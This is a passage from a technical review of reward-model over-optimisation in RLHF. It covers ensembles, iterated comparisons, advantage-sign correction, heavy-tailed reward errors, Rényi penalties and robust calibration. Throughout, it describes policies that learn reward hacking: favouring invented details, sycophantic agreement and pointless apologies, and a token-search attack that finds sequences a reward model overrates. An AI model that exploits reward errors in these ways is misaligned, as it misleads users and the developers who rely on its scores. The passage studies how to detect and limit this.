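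Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, neither the lowest score nor the disagreement penalty led to over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The best-of-N results are good evidence for the ranking view.

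Under PPO, ensembles prevented over-optimisation only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

The weakness of ensembles is that their members often make the same mistakes. If the two reward models in the example shared half their errors, the mean quality at N = 10,000 would be only 1.1. That is slightly worse than with one model, because there would be fewer overrated responses to pick the best from. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles do not prevent the exploitation of a misleading feature when every member rewards it.

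The two proxies of Wang, Du and colleagues disagreed about invented details, so combining them might have helped there. But both scored responses that agreed with a user's wrong answer about the same as other responses, so an ensemble of the two would have missed this error, even though the gold reward of those responses was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower.

Another approach is to remove misleading features from the reward model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train the reward model to keep only the information about a response that it needs to predict the preference labels. This can correct the ranking if the model would otherwise rely on irrelevant details. But if labellers tend to prefer longer answers, length helps to predict the labels, so the reward model will probably still use it.

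### Fresh comparisons

More reliable information about the ranking has to come from new judgements, preferably of the responses that the policy now produces. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, a gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it.

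In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked best, partly because it had more data. But using only the latest comparisons also worked much better than the first round, even though the number of comparisons was the same, so it matters which responses people compare.

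Over-optimisation became milder but did not disappear, and most methods improved little after three rounds. Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing returns. By their formula, splitting a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score, so the second round adds more than the third. But their calculation assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, which worked badly in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Policies that had over-optimised once seldom recovered, and the most reliable method was to restart from the original model in every round. The policies in these experiments had only 410 million parameters, so larger ones might recover more easily.

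Developers can also check some responses during training. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random share of responses, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set amount. They made the penalty smaller when checks were more frequent, so that the expected penalty stayed constant. Checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points, while rare checks with large penalties hardly helped.

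Huang and colleagues update the reward model during training without new labels. For each prompt, they treat the policy's highest-scoring response as the winner and its lowest-scoring response as the loser. They also feed the policy's hidden states into the reward model, and report win rates 5 to 8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2. The hidden states could improve the ranking, but the winner and loser labels cannot correct the ranking of a response that the reward model mistakenly ranks highest.

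### The sign of the advantage

Ono and colleagues focus on whether each update moves the policy in the right direction. They use a variant of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If the advantage has the wrong sign, training makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely.

If $h_j$ is the hidden state for response $j$ and $w$ is the reward model's final weight vector, the response's advantage is $w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average hidden state. The smallest change in $w$ that could reverse the sign has length

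$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}$$

The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, so a response with a large $\Delta_j$ keeps nearly all its influence. If $\Delta_j$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, the update reverses direction.

The table gives win rates against human-written responses, as judged by a gold model. The ensemble used three smaller reward models and a penalty for disagreement.

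| | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| Sign method | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

The sign method did much better in two of these settings and made no real difference in the other. For Pythia, its final gold score was also higher than the peak of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training at its peak would not have matched it. The method still needed a KL penalty, and the gold score collapsed when the penalty was only 0.001.

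During ordinary training, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. With the sign method, it stayed around 60%. This supports the view that the errors lie in the ranking itself, because rescaling can't fix a random order.

But the sign depends on the group's average score as well as the order of the responses. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error in one score can shift the average and reverse the signs of other responses, as the apology's score did to the good answers in the earlier GRPO example. Rescaling can correct those reversed signs, but not the apology's own sign.

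### Forecasting the effect of a change to the reward model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested whether differences in scale explain what happens when developers change a reward model. They retrained copies of a proxy to place more or less value on headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Their forecast for any feature $f$, such as the number of headings, is

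$$\text{change in } f \approx \kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$$

where $\Delta r$ is the change in a response's reward and $\kappa$ depends on how far training has gone. The covariance is between responses to the same prompt. Computed before training, it explained 82% of the later changes in headings, list markers and length, after the researchers set aside two edits that caused responses to grow out of control.

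The same formula can forecast the gap between proxy and gold reward. After 20 to 30 steps, it ranked the six remaining edits almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, so the edits that had looked best early on tended to be the worst.

The spread of scores differed between the edited reward models by a factor of up to 1.56. A wider spread produced larger updates because the training algorithm did not divide rewards by their standard deviation. But when the researchers gave every reward model the same initial spread, the ranking still reversed, with a correlation of −0.60. It also reversed under GRPO, which removes differences in spread automatically. The overall scale therefore can't explain the late reversal, although equalising it roughly halved the extra growth in length under the edits with the widest spread. The experiment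 did not test curves such as a sigmoid.

Better reward models had more lasting benefits. Partway through training, some policies switched from a proxy trained on 3,000 comparisons to one trained on 80,000. Two hundred steps later, their gold reward was 0.27 standard deviations higher than for policies that kept the old one. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which had been about 0.7, was 0.38 smaller.

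### The reply from supporters of rescaling

Supporters of rescaling can accept all the best-of-N results but object that developers mostly train policies with a KL penalty and stop after a limited number of steps. How high a misranked response scores then determines how common it becomes before training stops.

The one-in-a-thousand example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a curve leaves scores up to 3 unchanged and squeezes all higher scores into a very narrow band just above 3. The order stays the same, so the best-of-N results do not change. With $\beta = 0.5$, however, the optimal policy gives overrated responses 5.6% of the time, with a mean quality of 1.7 and a KL divergence of 1.8. With the raw scores, a policy at the same divergence gives overrated responses 35% of the time and has a mean quality of 0.06, because nearly all of its divergence comes from making those responses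 more common.

As $\beta$ decreases, mean quality under the squeezed scores peaks at 2.2 near $\beta = 0.22$ and then falls. Rescaling lets the policy improve a great deal before the error starts to lower quality, but it does not remove the error.

The forecasting experiments support the premise that training stops early. With $\beta = 0.005$, features moved only about a quarter as far in 200 steps as the exact optimum implies. In longer runs that rewarded formatting more, the response levelled off as if the penalty weight were 0.003 to 0.0065 higher than it was. The forecast depends on the features' covariance with the reward, which changes if a curve shrinks the largest scores.

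How much rescaling helps depends on whether real reward models overrate responses by extreme amounts. Wang, Du and colleagues measured only modest errors. On average, the Qwen proxy scored answers with invented details just 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above answers that honestly expressed uncertainty, yet the policies still invented details almost every time. A curve that flattens only the highest scores would do little to correct a gap that small.

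## Whether heavy-tailed noise changes the answer

Heavy-tailed errors strengthen the case for bounding the reward, because a KL penalty may not stop a policy from gaining a lot of reward from a few wildly overrated responses. They support rescaling in general less strongly, since a response that ranks too high will still rank too high after its score is bounded. The few reward models that researchers have tested on ordinary text do not seem to have heavy-tailed errors, but it is unclear how common such errors are.

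### Where extreme values come from

Extreme values can arise in people's ratings, in the labels used for training, or in the trained model's scores for new responses.

Ratings on a five-point scale cannot be heavy-tailed, because no rating can be off by more than 4 points, but open-ended measures could be. The willingness-to-pay values in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, standardised for each labeller, had lighter tails than a logistic distribution, whose tails are already light. That is evidence against heavy tails, although there were only five labellers and each had a fixed budget, which discourages extreme answers.

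Heavy-tailed errors are more plausible in behavioural measures such as clicks and watch time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that feedback loops between a recommendation system and its users could produce such errors, but they do not measure any. Heavy tails are better established in financial returns, and would matter for a model trained to trade.

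Training on comparisons limits the influence of any one extreme opinion. If somebody thinks response A is 10,000 points better than B, the label records only that A won. The slope of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the score gap always lies between −1 and 0, which limits how strongly a single label can affect the gap. Squared error has no such limit. If the model predicts 5, a rating of 10,000 produces a slope 9,995 times as steep as a rating of 6 does. Vanhems and colleagues credit the bounded slope for the robustness of their ranking loss to heavy-tailed noise.

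The cap does not apply to the trained reward model's errors on new responses. Suppose a reward model correctly learns that people like answers with sources, and adds half a point for each one. Its training responses contain at most five sources, so the bonus never exceeds 2.5 points there. A policy that writes a list of 2,000 invented sources would get a bonus of 1,000 points, which is a huge error even though every label was right and no rater was extreme.

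### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If the reward is light-tailed, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward, and the possible gain approaches zero as the divergence does.

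Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-2}$ for $t$ above 1, so the average reward is 2. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a KL divergence of

$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}} \approx 0.0105$$

The extra responses add at least 10 to the average reward, since each scores above 10,000. The actual gain is about 20, because rewards above 10,000 average 20,000. With higher thresholds, the policy can get the same gain for even less divergence:

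| Threshold | Chance under the new policy | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.0105 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 0.00015 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 20 | 0.000002 |

If the chance of a reward above $t$ were instead $e^{-t}$, a policy that produced rewards above 10,000 once in 1,000 responses would raise the average reward by 10, but its KL divergence would be about 10. At a divergence of 0.0105, no policy could raise the average by more than 0.15.

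The exponential tilting formula breaks down here too. Its normalising constant $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy, which is infinite for this reward whatever the value of $\beta$. (Real models have a finite number of possible responses, so their rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well.)

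The policy in the example behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time, so its quality is about the same as before training, even though its reward has risen elevenfold. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more often increase both the reward and the divergence. They expect problems if developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, because a policy that already earns a large reward from rare, extreme responses can then earn more by making those responses more extreme, while giving up ordinary quality to stay within the limit.

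Bounding the reward prevents this failure. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 0.1% of the probability to other responses raises the average by at most 0.001, and no policy with a divergence of 0.0105 can gain more than about 0.07. PAR, the quantile transform and a clipped calibration map all bound the reward. But the bound has to apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the *average* reward would make the problem worse, because the policy could get nearly all the available reward from rare responses with extreme rewards and would then do best by keeping the divergence close to zero.

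Bounding the reward is harmful if its extreme values are real rather than noise. For example, if clipping gave a large loss and a ruinous loss the same reward, an agent that trades shares would have no incentive to avoid the ruinous one more.

### Selecting responses by rank

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold. They assume that quality and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the selected responses returns to that of the reference policy as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, the average instead rises without limit.

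The table shows this for responses whose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The normal error has a variance of 1, and the heavy-tailed error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$.

| Share of responses kept | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality, normal error | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Mean quality, heavy-tailed error | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

A sigmoid would not change any of these figures, because the same responses would make up the top 1%, most of them because of a large error. So a bounded reward lets the KL penalty limit the policy's gains again, but does not improve the quality of the highest-scoring responses.

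A hard cap can do more, because it creates ties. If every response in the top 20% gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the optimal policy approaches a mean quality of 0.8 as $\beta$ falls, at a divergence of $\log 5$, or about 1.6. Selecting more strictly would not increase the reward, so quality never falls. But the developer has to know where to put the cap, because a cap at the top 1% would lower quality to 0.2.

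### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested a reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and a 7-billion-parameter one called Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

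Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence scored only about 2.2, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The gains in the example above need far less divergence.

This is reasonable evidence that the tested models' errors were light-tailed too, because heavy-tailed errors would normally make the total score heavy-tailed. But the evidence comes from two fairly small models, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

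If errors are usually light-tailed, heavy tails cannot be the main reason for over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the rise and fall measured by Gao and colleagues came from errors that depend on quality, though they do not rule out heavy-tailed errors in those reward models. In their example, quality is standard normal. The reward model scores a response without error when its quality is below −1 or above 1, and otherwise makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet responses that score above 1 have a mean quality of 0.74, and those that score above 3 have a mean of only 0.34. At higher thresholds the mean slowly approaches 1 (the paper gives the limit as 0) but never exceeds it, because nearly all the top scores belong to mediocre responses with large errors.

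In the earlier example, one response in a thousand gets an extra 100 points. Those errors were enough to ruin best-of-N, although they aren't heavy-tailed either, since they have a maximum.

### When quality has a heavy tail too

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on how the error's tail compares with that of quality. When error and quality are independent and follow power laws, and the error has the lighter tail, the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring items approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative, and stricter selection can lower quality.

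A high overall correlation gives little protection in the second case. When quality has a fixed range and the error follows a power law, they estimate that selecting less than the top 14% can be counterproductive even when the overall correlation is 0.99.

They also simulated a recommendation system that shifts its users' tastes. A test that underestimated this effect correlated at 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The best of 100,000 versions of the system had a real satisfaction score of 56,539, while the version that did best on the test scored 986. The simulation is deliberately simple, so it shows only that feedback loops can produce this kind of failure.

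For language models, this comparison of tails makes it risky to treat every extreme score as an error. If a few responses really are hundreds of times more valuable than the rest, as when one corrects a dangerous medical mistake, the highest scores may be the most trustworthy. Bounding the reward would then discard the most important information. A Bradley–Terry score measures such differences poorly, so the argument applies mainly to rewards based on ratings or real outcomes.

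*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are independent. If the two are jointly normal, with any correlation, and quality varies more than error, average quality keeps rising with the score. In another of the paper's examples, low-quality items tend to have large, heavy-tailed errors, and average quality falls to its minimum of zero as the score rises.

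In that example, quality falls faster when the error's tail is *lighter*. The apparent conflict with the usual warning about heavy tails arises because the result compares items above the same score, and fewer items reach that score when the tail is lighter. If one instead keeps the same small share $p$ of items, their average quality is close to $p$ for every tail in the example. Changing the tail there means raising the error to a power, which hardly affects which items score highest.

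In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these mathematical results to argue that developers need a fixed limit on optimisation, because nobody can locate the point of failure in advance. They consider the harmful case the plausible default under strong optimisation. The measurements by Kwa and colleagues offer little support for that view insofar as it depends on heavy tails, but errors that depend on quality could produce the same harm.

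### Rényi penalties

Another response to heavy tails is to leave the reward alone and change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

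As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on responses that have become much more probable. In the example with the $t^{-2}$ tail, the policy makes rewards above 10,000 about 100,000 times as likely. Its KL divergence is 0.0105, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is $\log 101$, or 4.6. The Rényi divergence stays at 4.6 for the higher thresholds in the table, whereas the KL divergence keeps falling as the extremes become rarer and larger.

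Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward, provided the chance of a reward above $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$ (up to constants) for some positive $\theta$. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not those with a tail of $t^{-2}$, which falls more slowly. For that tail, Hölder's inequality gives a limit for any $\alpha$ above 2, but there is still no limit at $\alpha = 2$. With $\alpha = 3$ and a divergence of 0.0105, the average reward cannot exceed 2.54, compared with 2 for the reference policy.

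The optimal policy also changes. Instead of multiplying each reference probability by an exponential function of the reward, it multiplies it by

$$\big(r(y)-\tau\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The plus sign means that responses with a reward below the threshold $\tau$ get a probability of zero. The threshold rises as the limit on the divergence loosens.

In the earlier example, where a vague answer, a good answer and a pointless apology scored 0, 1 and 6, a Rényi penalty with $\alpha = 2$ lets the good answer's share reach 89% before the apology displaces it. The peak was 55% for the same raw scores under a KL penalty, 75% with a sigmoid and 87% with the quantile transform. If the apology scored 6,000, the good answer's share would never rise above its starting level of 49% with $\alpha = 2$. It could still reach 95% with $\alpha = 10$, because the apology's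 score enters only as its ninth root. A high-order Rényi penalty therefore limits the effect of extreme scores much as a bounded reward does, but with either method the apology still displaces the good answer as the penalty weakens.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the proxy reward from best-of-N grows slowly with N, and conclude that the method avoids severe failure. In the selection table above, however, quality falls back to the reference level no matter how slowly the proxy reward grows.

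### Changing the tails without changing the order

The most informative experiment by Zhang and colleagues changes the size of the scores and keeps their order. They replaced each reward $r$ with

$$\mathrm{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. With $\kappa = 8$, a score of 2 becomes 256, a score of 1 stays at 1 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. Because the function is strictly increasing, every ranking error in the original reward model remains and no new ones appear.

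The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for up to 1,500 steps of GRPO, using a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy reward model and a 1.7-billion-parameter gold model. Under a KL penalty, the original scores produced no clear collapse, but with the stretched scores the gold reward rose and then fell sharply as the policy moved away from the reference, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off.

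This experiment shows that bad spacing alone can cause over-optimisation, which best-of-N experiments cannot show. It is also good evidence for rank-based rewards, since a method that used only ranks would have treated all four versions of the reward identically. But the transformation is far more extreme than anything a Bradley–Terry loss is known to produce, so the experiment doesn't show that the usual reward scale is bad enough to explain the usual failures.

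Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to rare extreme rewards that dominate the updates. With GRPO's usual standardisation, no response in a group of four can have an advantage above 1.73, so the relative spacing within groups may matter more. Suppose four responses score 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2:

| Original score | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage with $\kappa = 1$ | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
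| Advantage with $\kappa = 8$ | −0.66 | −0.65 | −0.42 | 1.72 |

After the transformation, GRPO reinforces only the top response and discourages the second-best, which it would otherwise have reinforced. If the reward model tends to overrate the response it ranks first, this would speed up exploitation even without huge rewards.

An appendix measures how much the transformation thickened the tails by reporting the average of $e^{tr}$, which grows quickly when $r$ has extreme values. In the KL run, this average at $t = -0.4$ was 1.80 before the transformation and 5.77 million after it. Because $t$ is negative, the increase reflects very low rewards. It is consistent with a few scores near −47.5, which the transformation would produce from an original score of only −1.62. The paper's plots show that the transformed scores are more spread out in general, but the increase is not evidence about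 the high scores that a policy is trained to reach.

The comparison between penalties is also weak because every run used a penalty weight of 1. The Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi runs had a heavier penalty, and a larger weight on the KL penalty might also have prevented the collapse. Under the Rényi penalties, the gold reward rose steadily with the proxy reward over the range that the policies reached, but the runs don't show whether it would have kept rising beyond that range.

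In another test, Zhang and colleagues added zero-mean, heavy-tailed noise to the rewards. Training with Rényi penalties stayed stable, but the appendix lists no run with a KL penalty for comparison. If the noise is redrawn each time a response is scored, the policy cannot learn to seek it out. The test would then also differ from ordinary reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a consistent error, such as a reward model's tendency to overrate apologies.

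In their token-attack experiment, the reward model's error is consistent. The experiment follows TOMPA, a method in which a policy searches for token sequences that a reward model scores abnormally highly, even if they make no sense as text. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen policy against a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model that saw only the response, not the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4, the upper tail was lighter and the separate model's score levelled off.

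This qualifies the reassuring measurements by Kwa and colleagues, because a reward model's scores may look light-tailed on ordinary text and still include extremes that a thorough search can find. However, the setup favours such extremes, since a reward model that cannot see the prompt cannot penalise an irrelevant response.

### Outliers in the calibration step

Learning the order from comparisons protects the ranking from extreme ratings, but calibration is still sensitive to them because isotonic regression averages ratings, and an outlier can shift an average a lot. In the earlier example, five items in order of score had ratings of 2, 4, 3, 5 and 9, and the 9 alone set the top step. If that rating were 9,000, every new response with a higher score would also get a reward of 9,000, so training would push the policy towards the part of the range that one rating had determined.

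An outlier lower in the ranking can instead make the map give several items the same value. If the second rating were 400 rather than 4, the algorithm would pool it with every rating above it, and the fitted values would be 2, 104.25, 104.25, 104.25 and 104.25.

Vanhems and colleagues' proof that calibration recovers the true averages assumes that ratings have finite variance, but with a $t^{-2}$ tail the variance is infinite. Five-point ratings always have finite variance, and one outlier can move the average of a block of ten by at most 0.4. Heavy tails are therefore mainly a problem for open-ended measures such as payments, watch time or profit.

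Several alternatives to the average are less sensitive to outliers. Clipping limits each rating to a fixed range before averaging. The median doesn't depend on how far away an outlier is. A Huber fit treats nearby ratings as an average does but limits the influence of distant ones. Median-of-means splits the ratings into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. The table compares these methods on two blocks of ten ratings, using a clipping range of 1 to 5, a Huber cap of 1 point and groups of two.

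| Method | Nine ratings of 4, one of 1,000 | Nine ratings of 5, one of −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 103.6 | −95.5 |
| Clipped average | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Huber | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Median-of-means | 4 | 5 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |

All four robust methods are right to discount the rating of 1,000 if it is a typing error. But if the rating of −1,000 records that the response seriously harmed one person in ten, discounting it is a bad mistake, because the policy would learn to produce a response that it should avoid. We cannot tell from the ratings alone which is the case. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) describes the choice in robust regression as a trade-off between resistance to outliers and bias. For a reward, the bias is most dangerous when the rare extremes are real harms.

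Robust methods also give the least protection against outliers at the top of the score range, where protection matters most when optimising a policy. Álvarez and Yohai (2011), in *M-estimators for Isotonic Regression*, study isotonic fits that use a Huber-type loss in place of squared error. They assume symmetric errors, so that the robust fit and the average estimate the same value. For evenly spread scores, they prove that the fit at the middle of the range can withstand outliers in up to a third of the data. This limit falls to about 1% at the 99th percentile and to zero at the very top. Ordinary isotonic regression also has trouble at the ends of the range, where its estimate may not converge to the true value however much data there is.

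A robust loss therefore cannot make up for having few ratings at the top. A simple precaution is to merge the highest steps until the top one contains, say, 50 ratings. On a five-point scale, the standard error of that step's average rating would then be at most about 0.3. The policy would lose the incentive to improve within that step, but there would have been too few ratings to determine which of those responses were better.
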